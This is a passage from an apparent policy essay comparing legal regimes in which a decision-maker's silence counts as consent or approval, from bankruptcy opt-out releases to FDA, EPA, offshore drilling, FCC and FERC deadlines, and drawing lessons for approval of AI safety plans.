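Judges in Texas have been more willing to accept silence as consent. The bankruptcy court in Houston relied mainly on precedent in *In re Robertshaw US Holding Corp.* (2024), decided soon after *Purdue*, holding that the meaning of consent, including "deemed consent for not opting out", had long been settled in the district. Since the Supreme Court had declined to define consent, the court saw no reason to change the local definition. This reasoning explains why *Purdue* did not compel a change, but judges in the district could still be wrong about what creditors' silence means.

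Judge Lee Rosenthal of the federal district court in Houston gave a fuller defence in February 2026, in a case about the Container Store, a chain of shops. The company had agreed a restructuring with its lenders and filed for bankruptcy the next day. Only one of the eight classes in its plan could vote. The company sent everyone else a notice and a form, which warned in bold type that anyone who did not opt out would "automatically" consent to the release. The US Trustee and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected.

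Rosenthal gave two separate reasons for holding that federal law decides what counts as consent. The first rests on section 1123(b)(6). *Purdue* had held that the section does not authorize releases without consent, but she thought it could still authorize releases with consent. She relied on an older Supreme Court case about a company whose officers would be personally liable for some of its unpaid taxes. The plan directed the company's payments to those taxes first, which protected the officers, and the Court allowed this as an "appropriate" provision even though the Code did not mention it. She reasoned that if the power to approve a consensual release comes from a federal statute, courts must interpret that statute to decide what counts as consent.

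Her other reason was that a bankruptcy plan resembles a consent decree, an agreement between parties to a lawsuit that a judge makes into a court order. Federal courts have their own power to enter such decrees. If each state could define consent for this purpose, a state could pass a law tailored to bankruptcy releases, and the same plan could bind a creditor in Texas but not one in New York. However, as Cadwalader's *In re The Container Store Group* (2026) notes, Rosenthal also accepted that a consent decree cannot dispose of the valid claims of people who have not consented. The power to enter a decree therefore does not settle whether silent creditors have agreed.

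Rosenthal applied a federal rule under which silence is acceptance if the person making the offer has given the other person reason to understand that it may show assent. This depends on all the circumstances, including the quality of the notice, the creditor's economic incentives and the other protections in the case. The similar exception in the Restatement of Contracts also requires the silent person to intend to accept. Rosenthal instead inferred agreement from the creditor's interests, writing that courts can generally infer consent because a claimant knows that the reorganization, and the releases needed to achieve it, are in their financial interest.

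This inference is the most doubtful part of the decision. Suppose that the bankrupt company's plan offers our supplier $15 for a $300 claim and will go ahead whether or not this one supplier opts out. The supplier gets the $15 either way, but keeps the right to sue the directors only by ticking the opt-out box. If that right is worth anything, a supplier who understands the form should opt out, even if they want the plan to succeed. Silence suggests that the supplier did not read the form, thought the right worthless, or perhaps felt some loyalty to the other creditors. Silence supports Rosenthal's inference better when many opt-outs would cause the plan to fail, which is one of the factors she said courts may consider. Others are whether the form is easy to use, whether people used it, and whether the payment is fair.

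She also held that creditors who voted against the plan but did not opt out had consented to the release. In her view, a no vote may mean only that a creditor dislikes their own treatment, while not opting out shows that they want the reorganization to succeed. A creditor who wants more money might well support the reorganization, but her reading seems generous to the company, because another creditor might have ticked "reject" and assumed that this covered everything on the form.

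Her analysis of incentives did protect shareholders and the holders of subordinated claims, who rank behind other creditors. The plan gave both groups nothing, as the notice told them, and neither could vote. Because they had no reason to help the plan succeed, she held that their silence was not consent and that they would have to opt in.

The choice between state and federal law may matter less than these long arguments suggest. Cote thought that silence did not count as consent under either, Lane thought that a returned ballot with a blank box did under either, and Rosenthal added that Texas law also recognizes that silence can show approval. They disagree about how much a court may infer when a person received a clear notice and did nothing.

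### Silence as default

If a defendant has notice of a lawsuit and a chance to answer it but does not, the court can enter a default judgment against them. The defendant loses because they failed to answer, so the court does not need to treat their silence as agreement. A company could similarly argue that a creditor who ignores a clear notice of a release has defaulted.

Judge Craig Goldblatt of the Delaware bankruptcy court explained in *In re Smallhold, Inc.* (2024) why this argument no longer works. A default judgment gives the plaintiff relief that the court could have ordered after a trial. Before *Purdue*, a bankruptcy court in a circuit that allowed compulsory releases might have imposed the release over a creditor's objection, so it made some sense to impose it on a creditor who raised none. After *Purdue*, the court has no power to order the release without consent. A creditor would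 win simply by objecting, so the court can no longer impose the release by default.

Goldblatt still bound creditors who voted, for or against the plan, without ticking the opt-out box. He treated the returned ballot and the blank box together as consent. Creditors who had not voted, or had no right to vote, kept their claims. His result is thus close to the one in *Azul*, although lawyers often list *Smallhold* among the decisions against opt-outs.

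Rosenthal was not persuaded by Goldblatt's account. The Fifth Circuit had refused to allow compulsory releases outside asbestos cases long before *Purdue*, yet courts there had accepted opt-outs throughout, so opt-outs in Texas could not have depended on a power to compel releases. This fairly answers the historical part of Goldblatt's argument, but not his main point that once default is unavailable, a company has to show that creditors really consented.

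The decisions can be compared by what would happen to the supplier under each, assuming the plan pays its class something and the form is clear.

| Decision | Supplier throws the ballot away | Supplier returns the ballot but leaves the opt-out box blank |
|---|---|---|
| *Robertshaw* | Loses the claim against the directors | Loses it |
| *Container Store* | Probably loses it | Probably loses it |
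| *Smallhold* | Keeps it | Loses it |
| *Azul* | Keeps it | Loses it |
| *GOL* | Keeps it | Probably keeps it |

### The comparison with class actions

The best argument for binding people who never respond comes from class actions, where American courts do it routinely. In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a judgment can bind class members who have not opted in. An absent member can "sit back and allow the litigation to run its course" because others are protecting that member's interests. Rosenthal applied this reasoning "with full force" to bankruptcy. She pointed out that a committee of unsecured creditors owes duties to the creditors it represents, the US Trustee watches the case, and no plan takes effect without a judge's approval.

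In *GOL*, Cote rejected the comparison to class actions because nobody had followed the procedures for them. Under Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions, a judge must find that the people leading the case have claims typical of the class and will represent it fairly. The judge also appoints a lawyer for the class and reviews any settlement. These people are responsible for the claim that an absent class member might lose.

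A creditors' committee mostly bargains over what the bankrupt company will pay, whereas the supplier's claim against a director belongs to the supplier alone. Some creditors may have strong claims against the director and others none, and the committee may be glad to give up all of them for a slightly larger payment from the company. In the *Container Store* case, the company had settled the main terms with its lenders before it filed for bankruptcy, when there was no official committee to negotiate for anyone else. The US Trustee objected to the release, but the courts overruled most of its objection.

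Wendy Kinsella, a bankruptcy judge in New York, has tried to make the opt-out procedure more like a class action. Cooley reports that, in a case with many personal injury claims, she approved the procedure only to the extent that the committee approved it as "the de facto class representative". This means a group that represents the claimants has to consider the release and agree to it. The approach works best if the committee's members hold the same kind of claim as the people who stay silent and get nothing extra for agreeing.

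Class actions are also an imperfect model of consent, since a low opt-out rate does not show that members like the settlement. The law binds silent members because small claims would otherwise not be worth pursuing, and it relies on the judge and the class lawyer to make this fair. In bankruptcy, too, the argument from *Shutts* is strongest as a claim that silent creditors have enough protection, not as evidence that they agreed.

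### The appeals

Two federal appeals courts may soon decide how much of this survives. Gol appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, on 7 January 2026, according to Octus' *Gol Debtors Appeal District Court Decision Reversing Plan Confirmation* (2026). In the *Container Store* case, the US Trustee and the company both appealed to the Fifth Circuit in April. The Trustee wants to end opt-out releases, while the company lost on the classes that receive nothing and on a separate clause requiring the bankruptcy court's permission for certain lawsuits. Both cases still appear to be undecided as of early October 2026.

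The Second Circuit could decide *GOL* narrowly. Cote also found that the airline's plan had not given creditors a real opportunity to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gol Appeals Ruling Voiding Liability Releases in Bankruptcy Plan* (2026). If the Second Circuit agrees, it might not need to decide whether silence can ever be consent. If the two circuits do reach that question and disagree, the Supreme Court will have a good reason to take it up. Meanwhile, lower courts remain divided. Two weeks after Rosenthal's decision, a bankruptcy court in Buffalo rejected opt-out releases in the case of the city's Catholic diocese.

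### From creditors to a regulator

Even the courts most willing to rely on creditors' silence do so under a judge's supervision. The Heinses' silence counted as one class's acceptance, but a judge still held hearings and confirmed the plan. If the judge had done nothing, the plan would not have been confirmed. Under deemed approval of an AI safety plan, the regulator is in the judge's position, and its silence counts as the decision. Bankruptcy law therefore offers little support for letting a plan take effect when nobody in authority has looked at it.

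Bankruptcy case law gives more support to treating silence as assent when it comes from those the regulator consults. Suppose that an AI regulator must ask five other agencies about each safety plan, on subjects such as biological weapons and computer security. Waiting for all five could take months, so a statute might let the regulator proceed if an agency did not reply within 30 days. This would resemble the courts' treatment of silent classes under *Ruti-Sweetwater*. The rule that at least one impaired class must actually accept suggests that silence from everyone should not be enough. The regulator, or at least one agency with relevant expertise, would have to approve the plan expressly.

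Ballots also let a group decide even if most of its members ignore the question. In the example with 100 creditors, eight votes were enough for the class to accept. A regulator with a single head has no other voters, so it is closer to the Heinses, who were the only members of their class. A five-member commission could use a rule like section 1126 and count only those who vote, but it would need a minimum number of votes. Otherwise, one commissioner could approve a plan while four were away.

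Notice is the easiest part of this practice to apply to AI safety plans. The Container Store's form carried a bold warning of what would happen if creditors did nothing, and a developer could put a similar warning, with the deadline, on the first page of its filing. A regulator will normally know its own deadlines, but the warning could still help whoever opens the file. It would help the people at risk from the model only if someone published it.

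The creditor's financial interest is much harder to replace. Rosenthal could argue that creditors who expect a payment have a reason to want the plan to succeed. A regulator's staff do not (and should not) share in the profits from a new model, so one can't infer from self-interest that they approve of its release. One could infer approval from their duty to object to bad plans, but only if they had time to read this one. Members of the public who face a risk from the model and gain little from it are in some ways like the Container Store's shareholders, whose silence was not evidence of consent because they received nothing under the plan.

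Goldblatt's point about default may be the most useful one for drafters. A default judgment cannot give a plaintiff more than the court had power to order, and a statute could apply the same limit when a regulator misses a deadline. If the law forbids the regulator to approve a safety plan that lacks an outside assessment, the regulator's silence should not count as approval of such a plan. The developer would then have to show that its filing met the legal minimum before it could rely on the missed deadline, and a court could check this later even if the regulator never reviewed the filing.

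## Safety regulators: medicines, chemicals and offshore drilling

Unlike bankruptcy judges, some regulators of dangerous products work under deemed approval. Legislatures have set different defaults for different dangers. The US Congress used deemed approval for decades for selling medicines and making new chemicals, then abandoned it.

| Activity | Time limit | Effect of the regulator's silence |
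|---|---|---|
| Starting a US drug trial | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Selling a new drug in the US, 1938–1962 | 60 days, which the regulator could extend | The company could sell it |
| Selling a new drug in the US today | A target of 6 or 10 months for most drugs | The company must wait |
| Making a new chemical in the US before 2016 | 90 days, which the regulator could extend | The company could start |
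| Making a new chemical in the US since 2016 | The same | The company must wait |
| Burying untreated hazardous waste in the US | A final deadline of May 1990 for writing treatment standards | Burial becomes illegal |
| Exploring for oil in US waters | 30 days | The company must wait |
| Running an offshore oil installation in Britain | The company files months in advance | The company must wait |

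### Starting a drug trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the drug, the earlier laboratory tests and the planned trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency tells the company it is imposing a "clinical hold". The FDA can also let the trial start sooner.

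According to FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, which reprints the rule as it stood in January 2025, the FDA tells the company in writing the date it received the application. This makes the start of the 30-day period unusually clear. The company may ship the drug to the trial's doctors 30 days after that date, but the doctors may not give it to anyone until the application is in effect.

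A clinical hold is an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one that is under way. The FDA can impose one on an early trial if the drug poses an unreasonable risk or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. It therefore does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous before stopping the trial. Once a hold is in place, silence no longer counts as permission, and the company has to wait until the FDA says that the trial may go ahead.

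One comment on the FDA's rules proposed that a hold on a trial not take effect until the company had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing, unless the participants' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA replied in *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* that the procedure has to suit a system that gives reviewers little time to decide. Under the proposal, a company could have started many trials despite the FDA's objection, so objecting would often have had little more effect than not responding.

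Several features of an early trial make this default tolerable. The first trials of a drug usually involve between 20 and 80 people. Unlike people who live near a factory, they have been told the risks and have agreed to take part. Doctors watch them closely and can stop giving them the drug the same day. The small number of participants and the speed with which doctors or the FDA can step in both limit the harm from wrongly letting a trial start (H in the earlier calculation).

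The FDA's silence is also never enough by itself. Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* lists approval by an institutional review board as a separate condition. These boards review the ethics of research on people, and they have to say yes, so somebody outside the company has examined the trial even if nobody at the FDA opens the file.

An exception for some emergency research supports this explanation. When patients cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious, the company must file a separate application and may not start the trial without the FDA's prior written authorization, according to federal regulations reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. The FDA is still supposed to answer within 30 days, but the trial cannot start if the agency misses that deadline. The drafters were not willing to rely on silence when patient consent, one of the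 usual safeguards, was missing.

None of this proves that the 30-day rule is safe. Reviewers usually look at an application within the 30 days, so when a trial starts without a reply from the regulator, a reviewer may still have read the application and had no objection. The good record of such trials would then be weak evidence of what happens when nobody reads the application.

In 2026 the US government set out to make early trials easier to start, mainly because companies were moving them abroad. According to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), Martin Makary, then the head of the FDA, said in April that China had been starting four times as many first-phase trials as the United States. In *HHS Budget Hearings Offer Rare Opportunity to Reform FDA*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance blames the FDA's centralized review and its mandatory 30-day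 wait, and prefers Australia's system, in which ethics committees do most of the review.

Makary's own figures suggest that the 30-day wait is a small part of the problem. He put the average time to start a trial at about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China. If Congress abolished the wait, the American average would fall by at most about 8%, because companies spend most of that time preparing.

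*FDA budget proposal* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA asked Congress for an optional faster route in its 2027 budget request. NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology and national security, quotes the proposal's title, which calls for a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway". The House Appropriations Committee went further and, according to The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*, encouraged a pilot on the Australian model, in which review boards at academic medical centres would examine lower-risk trials in place of a full FDA review. The House passed the accompanying spending bill by 213 votes to 210, but the Senate had not yet taken up its own version.

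The proposal would move the express approval from the FDA to a board more than it would extend deemed approval. Makary complained that the boards are often volunteer committees that meet once a month, so the proposal would rely more on a part of the system he considered slow.

The pilot that the FDA has launched is more modest. Companies can apply until 30 October 2026, and FDA reviewers will look at each part of an application as the company finishes it. According to Cooley, the agency keeps its full authority under the pilot, including the power to impose holds. Reviewing in parts should also make it less likely that the 30 days run out before reviewers have understood the application.

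### Selling the drug

The 30-day rule covers only trials. According to CustomsMobile's text of the opening section of the regulations, a drug with an application in effect is exempt from the usual marketing approval only when it is shipped for the trial. To sell the drug, the company must wait for express approval, however long the FDA takes.

Under a 1938 American statute, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA postponed or refused it. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and told the company that its application was incomplete. Each time the company sent more material, a new 60-day period began. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects.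 In 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug.

The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market under deemed approval, but to do so Kelsey had to produce a new objection every two months while the company pressed her superiors for a decision. A less determined or busier reviewer could have let one of the periods run out. Her success also depended on the technical rule that restarted the review period.

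By the late 1980s, patients and companies were complaining that the FDA took years to give useful drugs express approval. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the FDA accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for "priority" drugs that promise a significant improvement. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved, but the agency can lose some of its funding, which gives it a strong reason to finish on time.

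### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether these deadlines had made the FDA careless. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates were very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal estimate ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

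The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, the comparison group was small and probably unusual, since each drug in it was either quick to review or had problems that delayed it past the deadline.

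Carpenter published corrected figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he accepted that the original study contained mistakes but said that the FDA's records also had errors and that his conclusion still held. In the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few of them to the comparison group could change the result considerably.

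In a later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) first examined whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 new drugs that it had approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the surge of approvals moved with it.

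That is good evidence that the deadlines caused the change in timing. It is hard to think of another reason why drugs would become ready for approval in month ten just when the FDA promised to decide by then.

The second claim is that the hurry made the decisions worse. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, Carpenter and colleagues compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the others:

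| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs |
|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times as high |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high |
| Company stops selling one or more forms of the drug | 1.54 times as high, not statistically significant |

They adjusted for the disease, the year of the application, whether the drug had priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease and how many drugs the company had already brought through the process. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that the damage came in the last stage of a review, when officials and the company settle the label and the plans for managing the drug's risks. This is plausible, because a reviewer short of time can cut the discussion of a label more easily than skip the main trial results.

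The study's weakness is that the FDA chooses when to approve each drug. If its reviewers finish the simple cases early and argue about the worrying ones until the final weeks, the late approvals will have more safety problems even if no review was rushed. The statistical adjustments correct for this only as far as the recorded variables capture the reviewers' concerns. The study also leaves out drugs that the FDA refused, and it does not compare the harms with the benefit to patients who got a good drug sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

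Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reject the second claim. Two of the three had also signed the FDA's letter about the original study. The three say the later study still contains clear errors and omits obvious confounders. When they corrected the data and added the confounders, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an interest in this conclusion, but Carpenter had already had to correct his data once, so the complaint about errors deserves some weight. The effect on safety seems possible but unproven.

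More recently, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no law requires this. Patients taking drugs approved in these periods suffered more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, official review deadlines did not drive the result. The researchers think officials were hurrying to meet targets they had set themselves.

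The FDA responded that almost 40% of its approvals came in December in the years before the 1992 law, and that approvals had been more spread out since. If so, formal deadlines may even have reduced the worst rush by giving each drug its own date. In any case, abolishing deadlines would not guarantee an unhurried review.

The FDA expressly approved all of these drugs. It hurried, even though its silence would have kept them off the market, because lateness lost it money and damaged its reputation. If silence had meant approval, the pressure to finish would probably have been greater, and drugs that the FDA failed to review in time would have reached patients. The studies contain no information about drugs approved by silence, because there were none.

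### New chemicals before 2016

Chemical regulation is a closer test because Congress changed the default for the same agency and the same kind of filing. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals. As it stood in the U.S. Code (2011), the Act barred a company from making a new chemical unless it had notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The EPA could use that time to ask for tests, restrict the chemical or block it. If the EPA took no action, the company could start making the chemical.

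The EPA did review new chemicals, but often with little data. A U.S. Senate committee report explains that the agency assessed a chemical's hazards from whatever data existed on it, from what was known about similar chemicals and from computer models. After production started, the company told the EPA, which added the chemical to a national inventory. Other companies could then make and use it without notifying anyone, except for any new use the EPA had singled out. A single unanswered notice could therefore open the market to all companies for as long as the chemical remained in use, whereas silence on a drug trial permits one study with a few dozen volunteers.

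The main complaint was about untested chemicals. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2016) wrote that the old law had essentially forced the EPA to let companies start making a chemical even when the agency lacked the information to judge it. Officials typically dropped such a chemical from further review, and production could begin when the review period ended. The rule gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because testing might reveal a problem that the EPA could act on, and without test results the agency had no evidence to justify a restriction.

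The Senate report also mentions a concern that the EPA never had to make an affirmative finding about a new chemical, so a business buying one could not tell whether the agency's scientists had judged it harmless.

### The 2016 reform and the backlog

The reform, named after Senator Frank Lautenberg, passed in June 2016 with large majorities from both parties. Under the current text on GovInfo, a company can no longer start on notice alone. The EPA must first review the notice, determine the chemical's risk and take whatever action that determination requires. If the EPA has too little information, it must issue an order prohibiting or limiting the chemical. Missing data now count against the company, which makes the rule a penalty default.

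If the EPA misses its deadline, it must still make a decision, and the company has to wait for it. The agency must also refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay. Having to pay a refund gives the agency much less incentive to decide on time than losing its veto would.

EPA (2016) stated in October of that year that new submissions would receive a final or interim determination within the 90-day period. But in February 2023 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that among the reviews the EPA completed between 2017 and 2022, it had typically finished within 90 days less than 10% of the time.

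The delays have continued. In early 2026 the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, counted 446 new chemicals under review at the EPA, 409 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for at least a year. The law lets the agency extend the 90-day review period by another 90 days, but that extension is too short to cover reviews that have lasted a year.

A count like this makes the average review look slower than it is, because slow cases stay in the queue longer. On any given day, a two-year review is eight times as likely to be in the count as a three-month one. The trade association also wants Congress to act. But GAO's figure avoids this bias because it comes from completed reviews, and it still shows serious delays.

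The EPA may have slowed down partly because silence no longer had consequences, as the theory of deadlines predicts. However, the reform also gave the EPA more to do for each chemical. Officials had to judge whether the information was sufficient, write an order if it was not, and reach a finding on every file, including those they would once have dropped. According to Manufacturing Dive, the EPA says it needs more money to improve its reviews. A change in the default, a stricter standard and a shortage of staff would all lengthen the queue. Because the first two took effect on the same day, the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

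The same difficulty affects the evidence of harm from delays. Chris Jahn, the trade association's president, told Congress that the programme was "broken" and that 70% of the members it surveyed had chosen to introduce products outside the United States because of problems with EPA reviews. These companies had an obvious reason to complain, and the figure does not show how many products they moved or whether those products were safe. Still, a delay of a year or more is likely to do some harm, and some of the chemicals in the queue may well be safer than the older ones they would replace.

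The reform's benefits are even harder to see, because cancers and damage to wildlife can take decades to appear and are then difficult to trace to one substance. Nobody can yet compare the harm from chemicals that entered the market under the old rule with the harm from those the EPA has reviewed since. The argument for the reform therefore rests mostly on the principle that a lack of information should not count as permission. That principle seems sound to me for substances that spread and persist, but applying it requires an agency with enough staff to make the findings.

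Some proposals for repairing the programme do not concern the default. In January 2025 GAO reported on manufacturers' views of the programme and on how the EPA manages it. It recommended that the division reviewing new chemicals do more to collect and use evidence about its own performance, and the EPA agreed. Industry representatives have asked for timely and predictable decisions. Congress could pursue these by paying for more reviewers, narrowing what they must examine or giving missed deadlines some effect again. Only the last option would bring back the problem of untested chemicals.

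### A deadline that threatened industry

Congress had earlier given the EPA a very different kind of deadline, which lawyers call a "hammer". The hazardous waste amendments of 1984, mentioned earlier with penalty defaults, banned companies from burying certain wastes unless the EPA wrote treatment standards in time.

Congress divided most of the listed wastes into three groups, with deadlines in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. The first two groups were subject to a "soft hammer". If the EPA missed the deadline, companies could temporarily keep burying a waste, as long as they used landfills of a certain quality and certified that they had no practical way to treat it. In May 1990, a "hard hammer" would make it illegal to bury any untreated waste that still lacked a standard.

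The EPA used the soft deadlines to leave some wastes from the first two groups for later. It signed the final set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day the ban would have taken effect. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down part of those standards, mainly because they let companies dilute some wastes without dealing properly with the toxic chemicals in them.

The EPA often misses deadlines but met the most important one, which is at least consistent with the hammer having worked. The contrast between the soft and hard deadlines also suggests that it did. But Congress attached the hammer to wastes it particularly cared about, and the EPA might have given them priority anyway. The adverse court ruling may reflect haste, or a difficult legal question that more time would not have settled.

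The hammer also applied to an entire industry at once, whereas deemed refusal of an individual licence holds up one applicant, whose competitors may welcome the delay. An AI law could use a hammer in the original way by banning releases above some level of capability until the regulator had published its testing standards. All frontier developers would then have the same reason to help write the standards, but also a reason to press for weak ones.

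### Offshore drilling in the United States

On 20 April 2010 a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Critics soon pointed to the time limit officials had faced when reviewing BP's plans.

The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act requires the Interior Department to approve an acceptable exploration plan within 30 days of its submission. The department must refuse a plan if the activity would probably cause serious harm and no modification could avoid this. The Act does not provide for deemed approval if the department misses the 30-day deadline, so a company would have to ask a court to order a decision. Even with an approved plan, the company needs a separate permit to drill each well.

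BP filed its plan in February 2009. The Minerals Management Service, the agency that then oversaw drilling for the department, expressly approved it on 6 April, so the question of deemed approval did not arise. The agency approved the plan without a detailed environmental review of the well, which was its routine practice for this part of the Gulf.

*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the disaster, treated the 30-day limit as one reason for these thin reviews, because a serious environmental study takes longer than a month. The limit affected the quality of the decision even though silence had no legal effect. The drug studies suggest that deadlines may have affected the FDA's decisions in the same way.

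It is much less clear that a longer review would have prevented the blowout. The commission traced the disaster mainly to management failures at BP and its contractors. The cement at the bottom of the well did not hold, and the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them. Many of the key decisions came in the last days before the accident, more than a year after the agency had approved the plan. With another two months to study the plan, officials could have asked better questions about what BP would do if it lost control of a well, but they could hardly have foreseen that the crew would misread a test.

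The commission also found that the agency lacked engineers with the necessary expertise and collected revenue from the drilling it was supposed to make safe. An express approval from such an agency gives little assurance of safety. How much express approval adds over deemed approval therefore depends on what the officials who sign the approvals are able to check.

### The British safety case

Britain had rebuilt its own system after a worse accident, the explosions and fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator should have to write a "safety case", and regulations followed in 1992.

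In a safety case, the operator identifies how a particular installation could have a major accident and argues that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator has to make this argument because it knows the installation best. The regulator examines the case, asks questions and decides whether to accept it. Operators of new production platforms have had to submit the case about six months before they start operating. They may not operate until the regulator has accepted it, so silence from the regulator has the effect of a refusal.

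Of these regimes, the safety case regime is the closest to an AI safety plan. In both, the company sets out its own methods in a document, and the authority judges whether they are good enough. A regulator can sometimes use a checklist to confirm quickly that a company has installed the right valve, but it has to read a safety case to judge the argument, so silence is especially poor evidence that the case is sound.

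The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster wanted the United States to adopt something similar for individual rigs and wells, alongside its existing technical rules. It noted that from 2004 to 2009 the rate of deaths per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

The comparison cannot show that mandatory acceptance saves lives, because European regulators also had more specialist staff, and the two regions differ in their installations, their weather and their workers' training and union membership. Approval by silence cannot explain the gap either, since neither region allowed it. Deaths at work mostly result from falls, crane accidents and helicopter crashes, so they are only weak evidence about the chance of a blowout.

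In Britain, an operator planning to drill a well from an installation with an accepted safety case normally notifies the regulator at least 21 days ahead and does not need a separate acceptance. The regulator can intervene if something looks wrong. As with drug trials, the law lets a limited step go ahead if the regulator stays silent, when someone has already examined the wider arrangements and can still stop the work. The European rule on plans for testing AI systems in real-world conditions applies a similar idea to a limited activity, but there are not yet decades of experience with it.

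## Economic regulators and general licensing laws that treat silence as approval

When a regulator expressly approves something harmful, the people harmed can usually go to court, where a judge decides whether the regulator's reasons are good enough. An approval by silence comes without reasons, and the regulator may not have made a decision at all. American courts have had to work out who is responsible for such approvals in disputes over broadband and electricity, where a mistaken approval mostly costs people money.

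### A tie at the telephone regulator

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American telephone and broadband companies. A company can petition the FCC to stop applying a particular rule to it, which is called "forbearance". The FCC must agree if the petition meets certain conditions. If the FCC does not respond within a year, plus a possible 90-day extension, the law treats the petition as granted, as explained by the D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington.

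Verizon filed such a petition for its broadband services. One of the FCC's five seats was vacant, and the other four commissioners split two to two on a draft order that would have granted only part of the petition. The deadline passed without an order, so the FCC issued a press release announcing that the petition had been granted by operation of law. Verizon got everything it had asked for, which was more than the draft's two supporters had been willing to give.

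Verizon's competitors sued, but the D.C. Circuit found that it had nothing to review. Judge Randolph (2007), in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, reasoned that the FCC acts only by majority vote, so a tie is not an act of the FCC. "Congress, not the Commission" had granted the petition, by deciding in advance that a petition would be granted if the FCC did not deny it. The statute had replaced the general rule, which the competitors relied on, that a tie leaves things as they were.

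The court also asked where it would look for the FCC's reasons if it did review the outcome. Courts judge an agency's decision by the agency's own explanation, and even if they like the result, they send the case back if the explanation is bad. The two commissioners who backed the draft had issued a statement, but they did not speak for the FCC and had not wanted to grant the whole petition.

The competitors warned that the FCC could now avoid judicial review by doing nothing whenever it favoured a petition. Randolph answered that Congress had chosen this system and that nobody had shown any abuse. He accepted that the court would lack power in "what may be the hardest cases", because difficult petitions are the most likely to divide the commissioners.

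This seems to be the right reading of the statute, but it leaves nobody accountable for the result, because a competitor cannot ask a court to send the petition back to Congress for better reasons.

The rule also gives applicants another argument to make in court. When the FCC granted only part of a petition from Qwest, another telephone company, Qwest argued that the FCC had missed its deadline, so the whole petition should count as granted (D.C. Circuit (2007)).

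### New England's electricity bill

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity prices, which by law must be "just and reasonable". A utility that wants to change a rate files the new rate with FERC, and it takes effect after 60 days unless FERC intervenes. FERC can suspend the new rate for up to five months while it holds a hearing.

ISO New England, a nonprofit company that runs the region's electricity markets, holds an annual auction in which power suppliers promise to have capacity available three years later. The price starts high and falls, and suppliers drop out until just enough capacity remains. The February 2014 auction had too little competition, so ISO New England set prices under its fallback rules. The cost of a year's capacity rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion.

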